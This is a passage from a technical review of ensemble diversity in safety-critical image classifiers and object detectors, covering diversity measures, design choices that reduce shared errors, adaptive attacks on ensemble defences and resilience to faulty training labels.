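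The link between diversity measures and the accuracy of the vote weakened when dependence varied between pairs of classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers, each right on 18 of 30 objects, could share their errors. Nine of the ten measures had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the accuracy of the vote. For 14,700 ensembles of three simple classifiers trained on breast cancer data, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.38. For ensembles of nine, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.30, although double fault reached −0.95 in one case. They concluded that designing for diversity makes sense but that nobody had yet found a useful way to measure it.

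Double fault is a partial exception because it also reflects accuracy. Shipp and Kuncheva had also found that only double fault and a measure of difficulty correlated reasonably well with majority voting, which did not surprise them because both are indirectly connected to the ensemble's accuracy.

Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006) explained these inconsistent results in *An analysis of diversity measures*. They showed that six of the measures depend only on the members' average accuracy and the square of the number of wrong members, summed over all images. Both quantities are the same for the two arrangements of A, B and C above (the sum is 3,360), so the arrangements are equally diverse on all six measures. Yet one leads to at most 310 majority errors and the other to as many as 690. Tang and colleagues also used each measure to select 150 classifiers from a pool of 300 on 11 two-class tasks.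 The selected ensembles improved on a single classifier in only two tasks.

Later results with deep networks are mixed. In *A Diversity-optimized Deep Ensemble Approach for Accurate Plant Leaf Disease Detection* (2025), the correlations of five measures with ensemble accuracy ranged from −0.43 to 0.55, and the paper's own measure had the highest. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports positive correlations for the two measures it uses to select vision-language models.

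The scatter is probably partly because most studies compare ensembles whose members also differ in accuracy. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* found that the measures it examined were closely tied to members' accuracy. It recommends controlling for accuracy, comparing the ensemble with its strongest member, and checking the selection on new data. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) shows that disagreement must be large relative to the average error rate to guarantee an improvement. A and B give different answers on 4.4% of images and are wrong on 5%, so an ensemble of members like them has limited room to improve.

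*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) gives a more general reason not to maximise diversity alone. It expresses an ensemble's expected loss as the members' average bias plus their average variance, minus diversity. Bias is systematic error, and variance is sensitivity to chance in training. Extra diversity doesn't reduce the expected loss if the combined increase in average bias and variance is larger.

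### Coverage and certainty for object detectors

Image-level counts are too coarse for a detector that must find several objects in each image. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Shunsuke Nagao and Fumio Machida therefore redefine coverage and certainty for individual objects. In their example, an image contains a person, a bike and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bike, and neither finds the dog. Neither detector finds all three objects, so image-level coverage and certainty are both zero. At the object level, coverage is 2/3 (the person and the bike) and certainty is 1/3 (the person).

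For each image, the calculation begins with a list of all real objects and all false detections by any member. Coverage is 1 minus the share of the list that every member got wrong, averaged over the images. Certainty is 1 minus the share that at least one member got wrong. The averaging gives an image with one object the same weight as an image with twenty. More seriously, false detections made by only one member lengthen the list without adding to the shared errors, so a member with many false detections can raise the ensemble's coverage.

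Nagao and Machida state that the system's reliability lies between certainty and coverage under any voting strategy. They argue that voting cannot correct an error that all members make and never discards a detection that all members got right. These bounds hold only if the system always outputs an answer that at least one member gave and keeps every answer on which all members agree.

Averaging the members' probabilities can raise reliability above the upper limit set by coverage. Suppose a speed sign reads 30. One member gives "20", "30" and "70" probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the other gives them 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. Both members are wrong, but the average is highest for "30". Rejection can also raise reliability above the limit, because the researchers define reliability as the probability that the system does not output an error. If the system rejects images on which A and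 B disagree, it outputs an error on 250 of 10,000 images, so its reliability is 97.5%, above the coverage of 96.9%.

Nagao and Machida tested their measures on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In one experiment, the small detector YOLOv8n processed the views from up to five front cameras, with 2,000 images per camera. Going from one camera to five raised coverage from 0.806 to 0.903 and lowered certainty from 0.806 to 0.687. In another experiment, up to five different detectors processed the centre camera's view. With all five, coverage was 0.956 and certainty was 0.628.

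Coverage cannot fall when another member joins, so these increases do not show that the output improved. The researchers also calculated mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that penalises both missed objects and false detections. They tested three rules, which kept a detection if any member, at least half of the members, or all members reported it. With five cameras instead of one, mAP fell from 0.522 to between 0.308 and 0.387, depending on the rule, partly because the experiment scored the side cameras against the objects as seen from the centre. When the members were different detectors, the highest mAP was 0.609, from four detectors under the at-least-half rule. Adding a fifth lowered it to 0.559.

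Nagao and Machida added two more versions of YOLO, making a pool of seven detectors, and tested all 21 pairs and all 35 triples. The table shows a selection of these combinations.

| Detectors | Coverage | Certainty | mAP, any member | mAP, all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, SSD (highest coverage of any pair) | 0.929 | 0.678 | 0.551 | 0.445 |
| YOLOv8n, YOLOv11n (highest certainty of any pair) | 0.855 | 0.768 | 0.509 | 0.472 |
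| SSD, YOLOv5n (lowest coverage of any pair) | 0.842 | 0.702 | 0.473 | 0.396 |
| RT-DETR, FCOS, SSD (highest coverage of any triple) | 0.947 | 0.641 | 0.556 | 0.412 |
| YOLOv8n, RetinaNet, YOLOv11n (highest certainty of any triple) | 0.914 | 0.737 | 0.585 | 0.485 |
| YOLOv8n, RetinaNet, FCOS (highest mAP of any triple) | 0.939 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.493 |

The researchers conclude that different architectures give higher coverage and similar ones give higher certainty. Pairs of YOLO versions fit this pattern, with coverage of about 0.85, but the lowest coverage came from SSD and YOLOv5n, which have different architectures. High coverage also didn't guarantee a good output, since the pair and the triple with the highest coverage both had a lower mAP than FCOS alone (0.570). Only one of the 35 triples beat RetinaNet alone (0.588), by 0.005.

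Across the triples, coverage correlated with mAP at 0.72 under the any-member rule, 0.61 under the at-least-half rule and 0.41 under the all-members rule. Certainty correlated with mAP at 0.47 under the all-members rule and hardly at all under the other two. Nagao and Machida therefore suggest requiring unanimity when certainty is high, but their mAP results do not support this. All 35 triples, including the one with the highest certainty, had a lower mAP under the all-members rule than under the any-member rule.

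They also suggest that a third detector should have low certainty with each of the first two. When the first two are FCOS and SSD, RT-DETR fits this description well and gives the highest coverage. However, YOLOv5n has lower certainty with both FCOS and SSD than YOLOv11n does, but adding it gives slightly less coverage (0.937 versus 0.941). Each detector appears in 15 of the 35 triples, and all the images come from one simulated town, so even the clearer patterns may not hold elsewhere.

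### Overlap by operating condition and by severity

Sharkey and Sharkey point out that diversity is defined only with respect to a particular test set. A different mix of images can therefore give a different overlap between the same members. Suppose the 10,000 images in the example consist of 9,000 daytime scenes and 1,000 night scenes:

| | Day | Night | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by each member | 270 (3%) | 230 (23%) | 500 (5%) |
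| Shared failures | 100 (1.1%) | 210 (21%) | 310 (3.1%) |
| Error correlation (ρ) | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

At night, when A makes errors most often, B is right on only 20 of the 230 images that A gets wrong, so adding B helps very little. For a vehicle that does half of its driving at night, both members would be wrong on about 11% of images instead of 3.1%.

Because difficulty is uneven, pooling day and night results can also create a correlation that is absent from both. If A and B had the error rates in the table but failed independently within each condition, they would share about 61 failures in total instead of 25. The remedy would then be to improve night performance rather than increase diversity.

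Dangerous errors also need to be counted separately, because all the measures in this section give every error the same weight. Suppose that 40 of each member's 500 errors are misreadings of a speed limit of 20 as 70, and that both members make this error on 36 of the same images. B is right on 38% of the images that A gets wrong, but it avoids only 10% of A's dangerous errors.

Nagao and Machida cite measures for single detectors that account for an object's distance, collision risk or time to collision. Their own measures, coverage and certainty, treat all objects alike, and they do not break down their results by weather, lighting or severity. Developers can fill this gap with a separate four-cell table for each operating condition and each dangerous confusion, although the counts for rare conditions will be small and the resulting correlations uncertain.

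## Which design and training choices make errors overlap less?

Ensemble members' errors overlap less when they train on different data or objectives, or receive different views of the scene. A new random seed or a small change in architecture has much less effect. Several of these changes also make the members less accurate, so lower error correlation does not always mean fewer shared failures.

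Suppose a developer replaces A and B from the earlier example with two networks whose errors have a correlation of 0.50 instead of 0.60. Each new network is wrong on 600 of the 10,000 images, compared with 500 before. Both new networks are wrong on about 318 of the same images (0.06² + 0.50 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0318), slightly more than the 310 for A and B.

### Random seed, architecture and training subset

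A new random seed gives a network different starting weights, a different architecture changes which patterns it learns easily, and a different training subset changes which examples it sees. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) compared these choices on pairs of small convolutional networks, using handwritten letters from EMNIST (26 classes) and images from CIFAR-10.

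The networks in a pair could differ in the rule for drawing their starting weights, in their architecture (one had a third convolutional layer) or in their training data (each was trained on a separate half of the data). Even pairs that matched in all three respects had different random starting weights. The correlations and accuracies below are averages over ten runs. The "both wrong" columns are calculated from these averages with the formula p² + ρp(1 − p).

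| Difference within the pair | EMNIST: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong | CIFAR-10: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values only | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22.3% |
| Rule for starting weights | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.2% | 22.6% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 22.7% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26.3% |
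| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 25.9% |

Training the two networks on separate data was the only choice that lowered the correlation between their errors, but the share of images that both misclassified stayed the same for EMNIST letters and rose for CIFAR-10 photographs. For every kind of pair, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the networks' errors were independent.

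The loss of accuracy is hard to explain. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on only half of the data so that pairs with shared data would have no advantage. If so, the networks with separate halves trained on as many images as the others and should have been about as accurate. The experiment therefore does not show how much separate data would reduce the overlap at equal accuracy. The two halves also came from one collection, with the same labelling rules and image sources. Two separately collected datasets might reduce the overlap more, and neither network would have to train on fewer images.

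Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For EMNIST pairs trained on the same data, ρ was at least 0.99 in the five most confident groups and about 0.45 in the least confident one. Training on separate data lowered ρ to about 0.27 in the least confident group, but ρ stayed at 0.96 or above in the four most confident groups. These high values are partly a result of the grouping, because two confident networks seldom contradict each other. Even so, a second network of this kind would expose few of the errors that the first makes with high confidence.

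Adding one layer is a small architectural change, so these results are weak evidence about mixing very different designs. Rosales and colleagues tested such mixtures on ImageNet, using all 364 possible groups of three from 14 classifiers, which included convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks designed by automated search. When they averaged the members' outputs, some groups were more accurate than their best member and others were less so. With majority voting, the great majority of groups did worse than their best member. They settled ties at random, according to *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023), a preprint of the same study. This may partly explain the voting results, because a random choice loses accuracy when three members give three different answers and the best member is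 right.

The researchers repeated the comparison on photographs with added lines, water drops and other patterns, and concluded that mixing architectures usually did not make an ensemble more resilient. However, the choice of a single architecture made a large difference. On the photographs with lines, ResNet50 classified only 35% correctly, while the vision transformer DeiT-base classified 64% correctly. Swin tiny, a transformer with 28 million parameters, reached 55%, compared with 52% for a convolutional network with 83 million. For a system that faces such conditions, replacing a weak network may therefore help more than adding a second one.

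Using different architectures helps little if the networks have a common origin. Rosales and colleagues also extracted 11 networks of different widths and depths from one large network whose parts shared weights. They combined these networks into 165 groups of three, which gained almost nothing over their best members.

### Pretraining data and objective

A network trained on a different dataset, or on a task other than predicting labels, can learn different visual features. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) measured this effect with 82 models in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They paired ResNet50 with models trained in increasingly different ways. They limited the main comparison to models with an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%, so differences in accuracy explain little of the result.

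The two models disagreed least when only their random starting values differed. They disagreed more when their training settings differed, more still when their architectures differed, then their training objectives, and most when they were trained on different large datasets. The benefit of combining the models increased in the same order.

ResNet50 classified 76.5% of ImageNet images correctly, and ALIGN, a model trained to match images with text, classified 75.5% correctly. Combining them raised accuracy to 83.4%, almost seven percentage points above ResNet50 alone. By comparison, five networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained separately on the same EMNIST data each classified about 91% of letters correctly, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 92%.

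Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues attribute the gain to specialisation. CLIP, another model that learned from images and text, did better on man-made objects, while ResNet50 did better on images of nature. Each model also tended to be more confident on the images that only it classified correctly, so averaging their predictions often gave the right answer. Two ResNet50 networks with different starting values did not show this pattern. When only the architecture differed, the models specialised somewhat, but not in particular groups of classes.

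A weaker model can also help if its training is different enough. Combining ResNet50 with a version of CLIP that was right on only 63.3% of images raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%.

The study does not separate the effect of the training data from that of the objective, because the models that disagreed most with ResNet50 tended to differ from it in both. Some had also learned from far more images, so part of the gain may come from the additional data. The researchers got the best results from averaging only after they calibrated all models by temperature scaling. A developer who combines two networks from different sources should do the same, because an overconfident network can otherwise dominate the average.

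Separate origins don't make errors independent in newer models either. In Bugaud's 2026 comparison of vision-language models, the correlation between models from different families averaged 0.53. A developer who uses a pretrained model from another company may be unable to check whether its training images overlap with those of the first network.

### Changes to the input, viewpoint and sensor

The easiest way to get a second prediction is to run the same network on a slightly altered copy of the image, which requires no additional training. This can correct an error if the image lies close to the boundary between two classes. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, compared this method with using different architectures and algorithms. A small convolutional network misclassified 130 of 2,520 images of Belgian traffic signs. The last column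 of the table, calculated from Machida's coverage figures, shows how many of those 130 images each alternative also misclassified.

| Alternative | Its errors in total | Errors shared with the first network |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 294 | 93 |
| Network with an additional convolutional layer | 157 | 96 |
| Same network, image rotated by 20 degrees | 551 | 102 |
| Network without convolutional layers | 247 | 106 |
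| Same network, image shifted by two pixels | 605 | 109 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 373 | 114 |
| Same network, image with added noise | 142 | 127 |

Adding noise corrected only 3 of the 130 errors. Rotating the image corrected 28, but made the network misclassify 449 signs that it had recognised in the original image. The network with an additional convolutional layer did much better, correcting 34 errors and making only 61 new ones.

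The network without convolutional layers made almost twice as many errors overall as the first network, but it recognised all 45 stop signs, including three that the first network missed. The first network still missed these three when the images were shifted, rotated or made noisy. It classified only 13 of the 45 stop signs correctly in both the original and all three altered versions, so a system that required all four answers to agree would have rejected or misread most stop signs. With so few signs, the comparison is only suggestive.

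A second viewpoint can supply information that is missing from the first image. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this with 3D-MNIST, a dataset of three-dimensional digits. They rotated each digit to five angles, projected each view onto a flat image and trained one network per angle. The errors of the five networks had a mean correlation of about 0.25, compared with about 0.67 for five separately trained networks that all received the same EMNIST images.

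Combining the networks also helped more. Individually, the five networks were right on 70% to 82% of the 3D digits, and their averaged prediction was right on 89%. But the two experiments used different tasks, and the 3D networks were much less accurate. Even their averaged prediction was less accurate than a single EMNIST network, although digits are easier to recognise than letters. The low correlation may therefore come partly from poor views, each of which hides different details. Two clear views of a road sign might not give a correlation as low as 0.25.

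Gottschalk and colleagues warn that their findings do not apply directly to combinations of cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors differ physically, so some causes of error, such as glare in a camera, do not affect them all. Each sensor also adds its own errors, and a network for one sensor may be much weaker than a network for another. Radar, for example, cannot read the number on a speed limit sign.

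### Training members to disagree

Developers can also train the members together and reward them for giving different outputs. To see when this helps, we need the training loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, write the loss of an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities as:

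Ensemble loss = average loss of the members − diversity

Diversity is defined here as the gap between the two losses. It can't be negative, because the loss of an average probability is never higher than the average of the separate losses. For squared error, the version associated with Krogh and Vedelsby, diversity is the average squared distance between the members' outputs and the ensemble's output. (*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* goes further and splits the average loss into bias and variance.)

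Suppose one member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.693, so diversity is the difference, 0.511. The ensemble's loss is much lower than the members' average loss because the first member's high probability offsets the second's low one.

Now suppose that both members give the correct class a probability of 0.99, so each has a loss of 0.010 and diversity is zero. If a reward for disagreement pushes one of them down to 0.80, diversity rises to 0.006, but the average loss rises to 0.117, so the ensemble's loss rises from 0.010 to 0.111. Increasing diversity therefore reduces the ensemble's loss only if diversity rises by more than the average loss does.

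Negative correlation learning applies this kind of reward by training all members at the same time and lowering the training loss when a member's output moves away from the ensemble's output. Rosales and colleagues used a version for classifiers to train ensembles of three ResNet50 networks. They set λ, the weight that controls the strength of the reward, to 0.2 because the networks failed to learn with larger values. The reward did not make the ensembles more resilient to corrupted images.

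A weighted sum of the ensemble's loss and the members' average loss gave better results than the other rewards on three of four kinds of corruption. By the equation above, this sum equals the average loss minus λ times diversity, so it also rewards diversity. The experiment does not show why it worked better. An ensemble of separately trained networks with different architectures gave more varied predictions than an ensemble trained for varied predictions, and it was more accurate on ImageNet (78.2% versus 76.1%).

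Gottschalk and colleagues designed a penalty to discourage two networks from choosing the same wrong class. When one network is wrong, the penalty grows with the probability that the other assigns to that wrong class. They first trained pairs of networks on EMNIST with different penalty weights. A weight of 7.5 lowered the correlation to about 0.5, and "joint accuracy" rose by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. A weight of 200 lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%.

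The gain of one point may not be a gain in the system's output. The researchers define joint accuracy in two ways, first as the share of images on which at least one network is right, and later as the accuracy of the combined output. The starting value of 93.5% fits the first definition, since both networks were wrong on 6.5% of letters in the table above. For five networks, the researchers reported the two quantities separately:

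| Penalty weight | Mean ρ | Accuracy of each network | At least one right | Averaged output right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 85–91% | 97% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 39–91% | 93% | 90% |

The penalty reduced the correlation but did not improve the averaged output at any of these weights. At a weight of 100, one of the five networks kept its accuracy of 91% while the other four fell to between 39% and 73%. Training had made the networks differ largely by making those four worse. The penalty also did not help in the 3D experiment, where the networks already received different views.

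Abe and colleagues tested rewards for diversity on a much larger scale. They trained 574 ensembles of three or four members each on four image datasets, using four ways to encourage or discourage diversity. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks, such as ResNet18, and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet18 networks fell from 71.5% without a reward to 71.1% with a moderate one and 70.2% with a strong one.

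Their explanation is that training cannot limit the reward to images that the ensemble would otherwise misclassify. An ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward increased diversity most. Large networks are right and confident on most images, so the reward mainly disturbs good predictions, as in the example with 0.99 and 0.80. Small networks make more uncertain and wrong predictions, which the reward can improve. Two further results support this explanation. Large networks that predict quantities instead of classes did benefit from encouraging diversity, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The harm was also smaller in classifiers trained to be less confident.

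Discouraging diversity did little damage to ensembles of large networks. In 74% of 149 experiments, ensembles trained this way performed as well as ordinary ones or better. The researchers judged the ensembles by their averaged output, so this result does not justify making the members of a safety system more alike. A system that rejects images when its members disagree also depends on how often they give the same wrong class, which accuracy and calibration do not measure.

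### Selecting members from a larger pool

A developer who has several trained networks can keep the combination that works best. Choosing members for diversity alone can lower accuracy, as Machida's results for 10,000 handwritten digits show. A convolutional network made 109 errors, a random forest 293 and a support vector machine 296. All three were wrong on only 66 digits, but Machida estimated that a majority vote would be right on 98.07% of digits, compared with 98.91% for the convolutional network alone.

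In the counts behind this estimate, the two weaker classifiers correctly outvoted the convolutional network on 20 digits, but both were wrong on 104 digits that it classified correctly. The network alone made 109 errors, so the vote had 193 potential errors (109 − 20 + 104). A majority vote of three classifiers is better than its best member only if the other two correct that member's errors more often than they overrule its right answers.

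When choosing ensemble members, accuracy is usually a better guide than diversity. Rosales and colleagues found that the members' average accuracy predicted an ensemble's improvement on corrupted images better than either of the two diversity measures they tested. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles, each made up of four networks with similar performance. At equal average performance, ensembles with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with one architecture. But the best ensembles consisted of the best networks, even though these gave very similar predictions.

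Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues obtained larger gains because they could use models with different training data. They started with a model that classified 82.9% of ImageNet images correctly and repeatedly added whichever less accurate model improved the ensemble most. The final ensemble classified 86.7% correctly, although none of the added models exceeded 77.4% on its own. The most useful first addition was always a model with a different objective, different training data or both. Abe and colleagues agree that reported gains from diversity in large networks depend on such additional data.

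These results favour starting with the most accurate network available and then looking for a second one that corrects its most dangerous errors. The developer should first search among networks trained on different data, because new architectures and training rewards for disagreement have helped less. The developer should also choose the combination using labelled images that are not in the final test set. Trying hundreds of combinations on the test set would make the winner look better than it is, partly because its members happen to fail on different images in that set.

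## Can one attack or one flaw in the training data defeat every member?

One altered image can defeat every member of an ensemble, and so can one flaw in training data that all members share. Voting helps against random mistakes in training data, but much less when someone chooses the images or labels to cause errors. A low error correlation on ordinary images is not evidence that voting will protect against such attacks.

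### Why one altered image can fool several networks

An adversarial example is a correctly classified image that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. People often cannot see the change. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) cites work in which such images still fooled a classifier that received only a photograph of them, so the threat extends to systems that take their input from a camera.

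Small changes to pixels can have a large effect because a network adds up contributions from thousands of them. Consider a simplified classifier whose score for "speed limit 20" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, where every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each pixel changes by 0.03, or 3% of its range, in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3.

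An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network that its maker did not target. Suppose a second simplified classifier has weights with the same sign as the first on 80% of the pixels. The same change then lowers its score through 8,000 pixels and raises it through 2,000, for a net fall of 1.8. Separately trained networks often learn similar patterns from the same images, so they tend to be sensitive to similar changes. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes an ensemble of networks with the same architecture in which the same altered images fooled every member.

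Transfer also helps attackers who cannot inspect the system. They can attack a substitute network instead, assuming that images that fool it will also fool the real system. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) states this assumption explicitly.

Preventing transfer does not make the ensemble safe. If the two simplified classifiers agree in sign on only half of the pixels, a change aimed at the first has no net effect on the second. But an attacker who knows both members can change only the 5,000 pixels on which they agree. This lowers both scores by 1.5, half the effect of an attack aimed at one member alone.

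The overlap measures in the earlier sections do not capture any of this. Members A and B of the running example are both right on 9,310 of the 10,000 images, but their four-cell table does not show how small a change to one of those images would make both wrong. Two members could share no failures on ordinary photographs and still misclassify the same altered one.

### Combining weak defences

Warren He and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They assumed an adaptive adversary, an attacker who knows the defence and alters images to get past it. For each test, they drew 100 images of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 objects and kept those the classifier recognised correctly.

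The first defence combined a general classifier with specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. Its designers expected that an attacker could not fool all of them at once, so disagreement among them would expose an attack. He et al. altered every digit so that the general classifier and all relevant specialists agreed on a wrong class picked in advance. The changes had to be 81% larger than those needed to fool a single network, but they were still small.

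Another defence, called feature squeezing, compares a classifier's outputs for an image with its outputs for simplified copies, which have fewer colours or less detail. A large difference triggers a warning. On CIFAR-10, images altered by an attack avoided the warning and had a lower average difference score (0.168) than the original images (0.225). A successful attack can therefore make outputs agree more closely than they do on ordinary photographs, and a system that rejects images when outputs disagree would accept the altered ones.

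The researchers also combined three detectors of altered images that other groups had developed independently, and flagged an image if any one of them did. The average change needed to evade detection rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small for people to see. Images made to evade one detector also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair.

Three failed combinations do not prove that every combination must fail. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that weak defences can complement each other if they are numerous and diverse enough, so it trains each classifier on images transformed in a different way. However, *CARE* (2024), a study of security applications, again found that an adaptive attack could easily defeat a simple ensemble defence.

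### Training members to have different weaknesses

Later defences trained the members together so that they would be vulnerable to different changes. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argued against making the members' errors more different, because deep networks are usually right and this would make them less accurate. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), keeps the correct class the most probable and rewards members for distributing the remaining probability differently. For a "20" sign, one member might give most of the remainder to "30" and another to "80". A change that pushes the first member towards "30" should then be less likely to push the second there too.

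Other methods change what the members respond to. GAL penalises members for being sensitive to changes in the same direction, and TRS also makes each member's output vary more smoothly around the training images. *DVERGE* (2020) uses image patterns that influence a network but that people do not notice. As *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) explains, DVERGE alters a training image so that one member's internal features resemble those of a different image, and trains the other members to give the altered image its original label.

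*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined ADP and two other ensemble defences on CIFAR-10. Each limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Defence | What differs between members | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities of the wrong classes | 48.4% (limit 0.01) | 0% (limit 0.01) |
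| Error-correcting codes | How each member divides the classes into two groups | 57% (limit 0.031) | Under 5% (limit 0.031) |
| EMPIR | Numerical precision of the network | 13.5% (limit 0.1) | 1.5% (limit 0.031) |

EMPIR did worse in the re-evaluation even though the permitted changes were less than a third as large.

The original tests had overestimated the defences because their attacks were too weak. For ADP, the search for altered images had stopped before it found the most damaging ones. The error-correcting defence had a different problem, known as gradient masking. Attacks usually rely on the gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the output. Gradient masking makes this information useless, so the attack fails even though the adversarial examples still exist.

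The error-correcting defence's reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5 was already a warning sign. That limit allows an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey, which leaves a classifier with nothing to recognise. With ten equally common classes, accuracy should then fall to 10% or less. The paper that introduced the defence nevertheless presented the overall decline in accuracy as evidence of genuine robustness.

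GAL, DVERGE and TRS each reduce transfer in their own way, so these results do not settle how well they work. But reduced transfer is not sufficient evidence for any of them, because an attacker can target all members together, as in the simplified example. The relevant figure is the whole ensemble's accuracy against attacks designed for it.

### The multi-resolution ensemble and its re-evaluation

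Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed another kind of ensemble in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Its members are small classifiers attached to different layers of a single network, which receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. The combining rule, CrossMax, rescales the scores so that no classifier or class can dominate. It then uses the third-highest score for each class, so one overconfident classifier cannot decide the result.

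The two researchers claimed 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also showed that changes aimed at a particular class produced recognisable features of that class, which is common in networks that resist attacks.

A first re-evaluation in November 2024 put the accuracy close to zero, but it contained a mistake. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the test had measured each round of changes from the previous altered image instead of the original. After 20 rounds, the total change could be 20 times the limit. The evaluators acknowledged the error and joined with a second group to publish corrected results, in Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*:

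| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard set of attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attacks in the last two rows had the same limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to gradient masking, which the random noise and CrossMax caused. They used only 100 test images from each dataset, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

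Fort reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that used all 54 layers of the network. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' result, because they tested the smaller, publicly available version. Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture, he showed altered images of a house and a sea, which the model had classified as a road and a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most people in the audience made the same mistakes. His objection is fair for those images, but he showed only two, and Zhang and colleagues found that many of their own alterations had no such visible meaning.

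The corrected report, which followed Fort's note of January 2025, lists three established ways to resist such attacks. Adversarial training adds altered images with correct labels to the training data. Certification proves that no change within a given limit can alter the answer. Randomized smoothing combines one network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image, often 1,000 or so, and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Smoothing is a form of voting, but its guarantee comes from the mathematics of the noise and does not require different members. *CARE* also claims that an adversarially trained ensemble withstood adaptive attacks. A developer who needs protection from attackers should therefore start with one of these methods rather than expect a second network to provide it.

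### Random faults in the training data

Training data can be faulty without an attacker, and ensembles have done better against such faults. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (2021), Chan, Narayanan and colleagues mislabelled, duplicated or removed random images in three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs in 43 classes. For each dataset, they trained seven networks with different architectures on the same damaged data and combined them by majority vote. They tested 308 configurations, running each one 20 times.

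| Training data | CIFAR-10: vote | CIFAR-10: best member | Traffic signs: vote | Traffic signs: best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 90.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| 30% duplicated | 86.9% | 84.6% | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| 30% removed | 82.0% | 79.4% | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| 30% mislabelled | 79.9% | 72.7% | 91.6% | 89.0% |

With undamaged data, the vote was less accurate than the best member on both tasks, but with 30% of labels wrong, it beat the best member by 7.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on traffic signs. The most accurate networks were not always the most resilient. On CIFAR-10, deeper networks generally lost more accuracy than shallower ones when images were missing or mislabelled.

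Chan and colleagues also measured resilience as the share of previously correct answers that became wrong after training on damaged data. By this measure, the ensemble was better than or comparable to every member, except when 80% of labels were wrong. But the comparison favours the ensemble. The researchers judged each network on all images it had originally classified correctly, and the ensemble only on images that all seven networks had classified correctly, which are likely to be easier. The accuracies in the table give a fairer comparison.

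Voting protects against these faults because they are random. If 30% of traffic sign labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other 42 classes, the correct label is still about 98 times as common as any particular wrong one. Members that make mistakes also tend to choose different classes. In one example where half of the labels were wrong, four of the seven networks misread a "70" sign, but each gave a different wrong answer, so no wrong class could win.

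Voting does not correct a systematic fault, such as every snow-covered "20" sign being labeled "70", because all members can learn it. The same is true if an attacker chooses which labels to change. Chan and colleagues did not test either case, so their results do not support a claim of protection against either.

### Limiting how many votes an attacker can change

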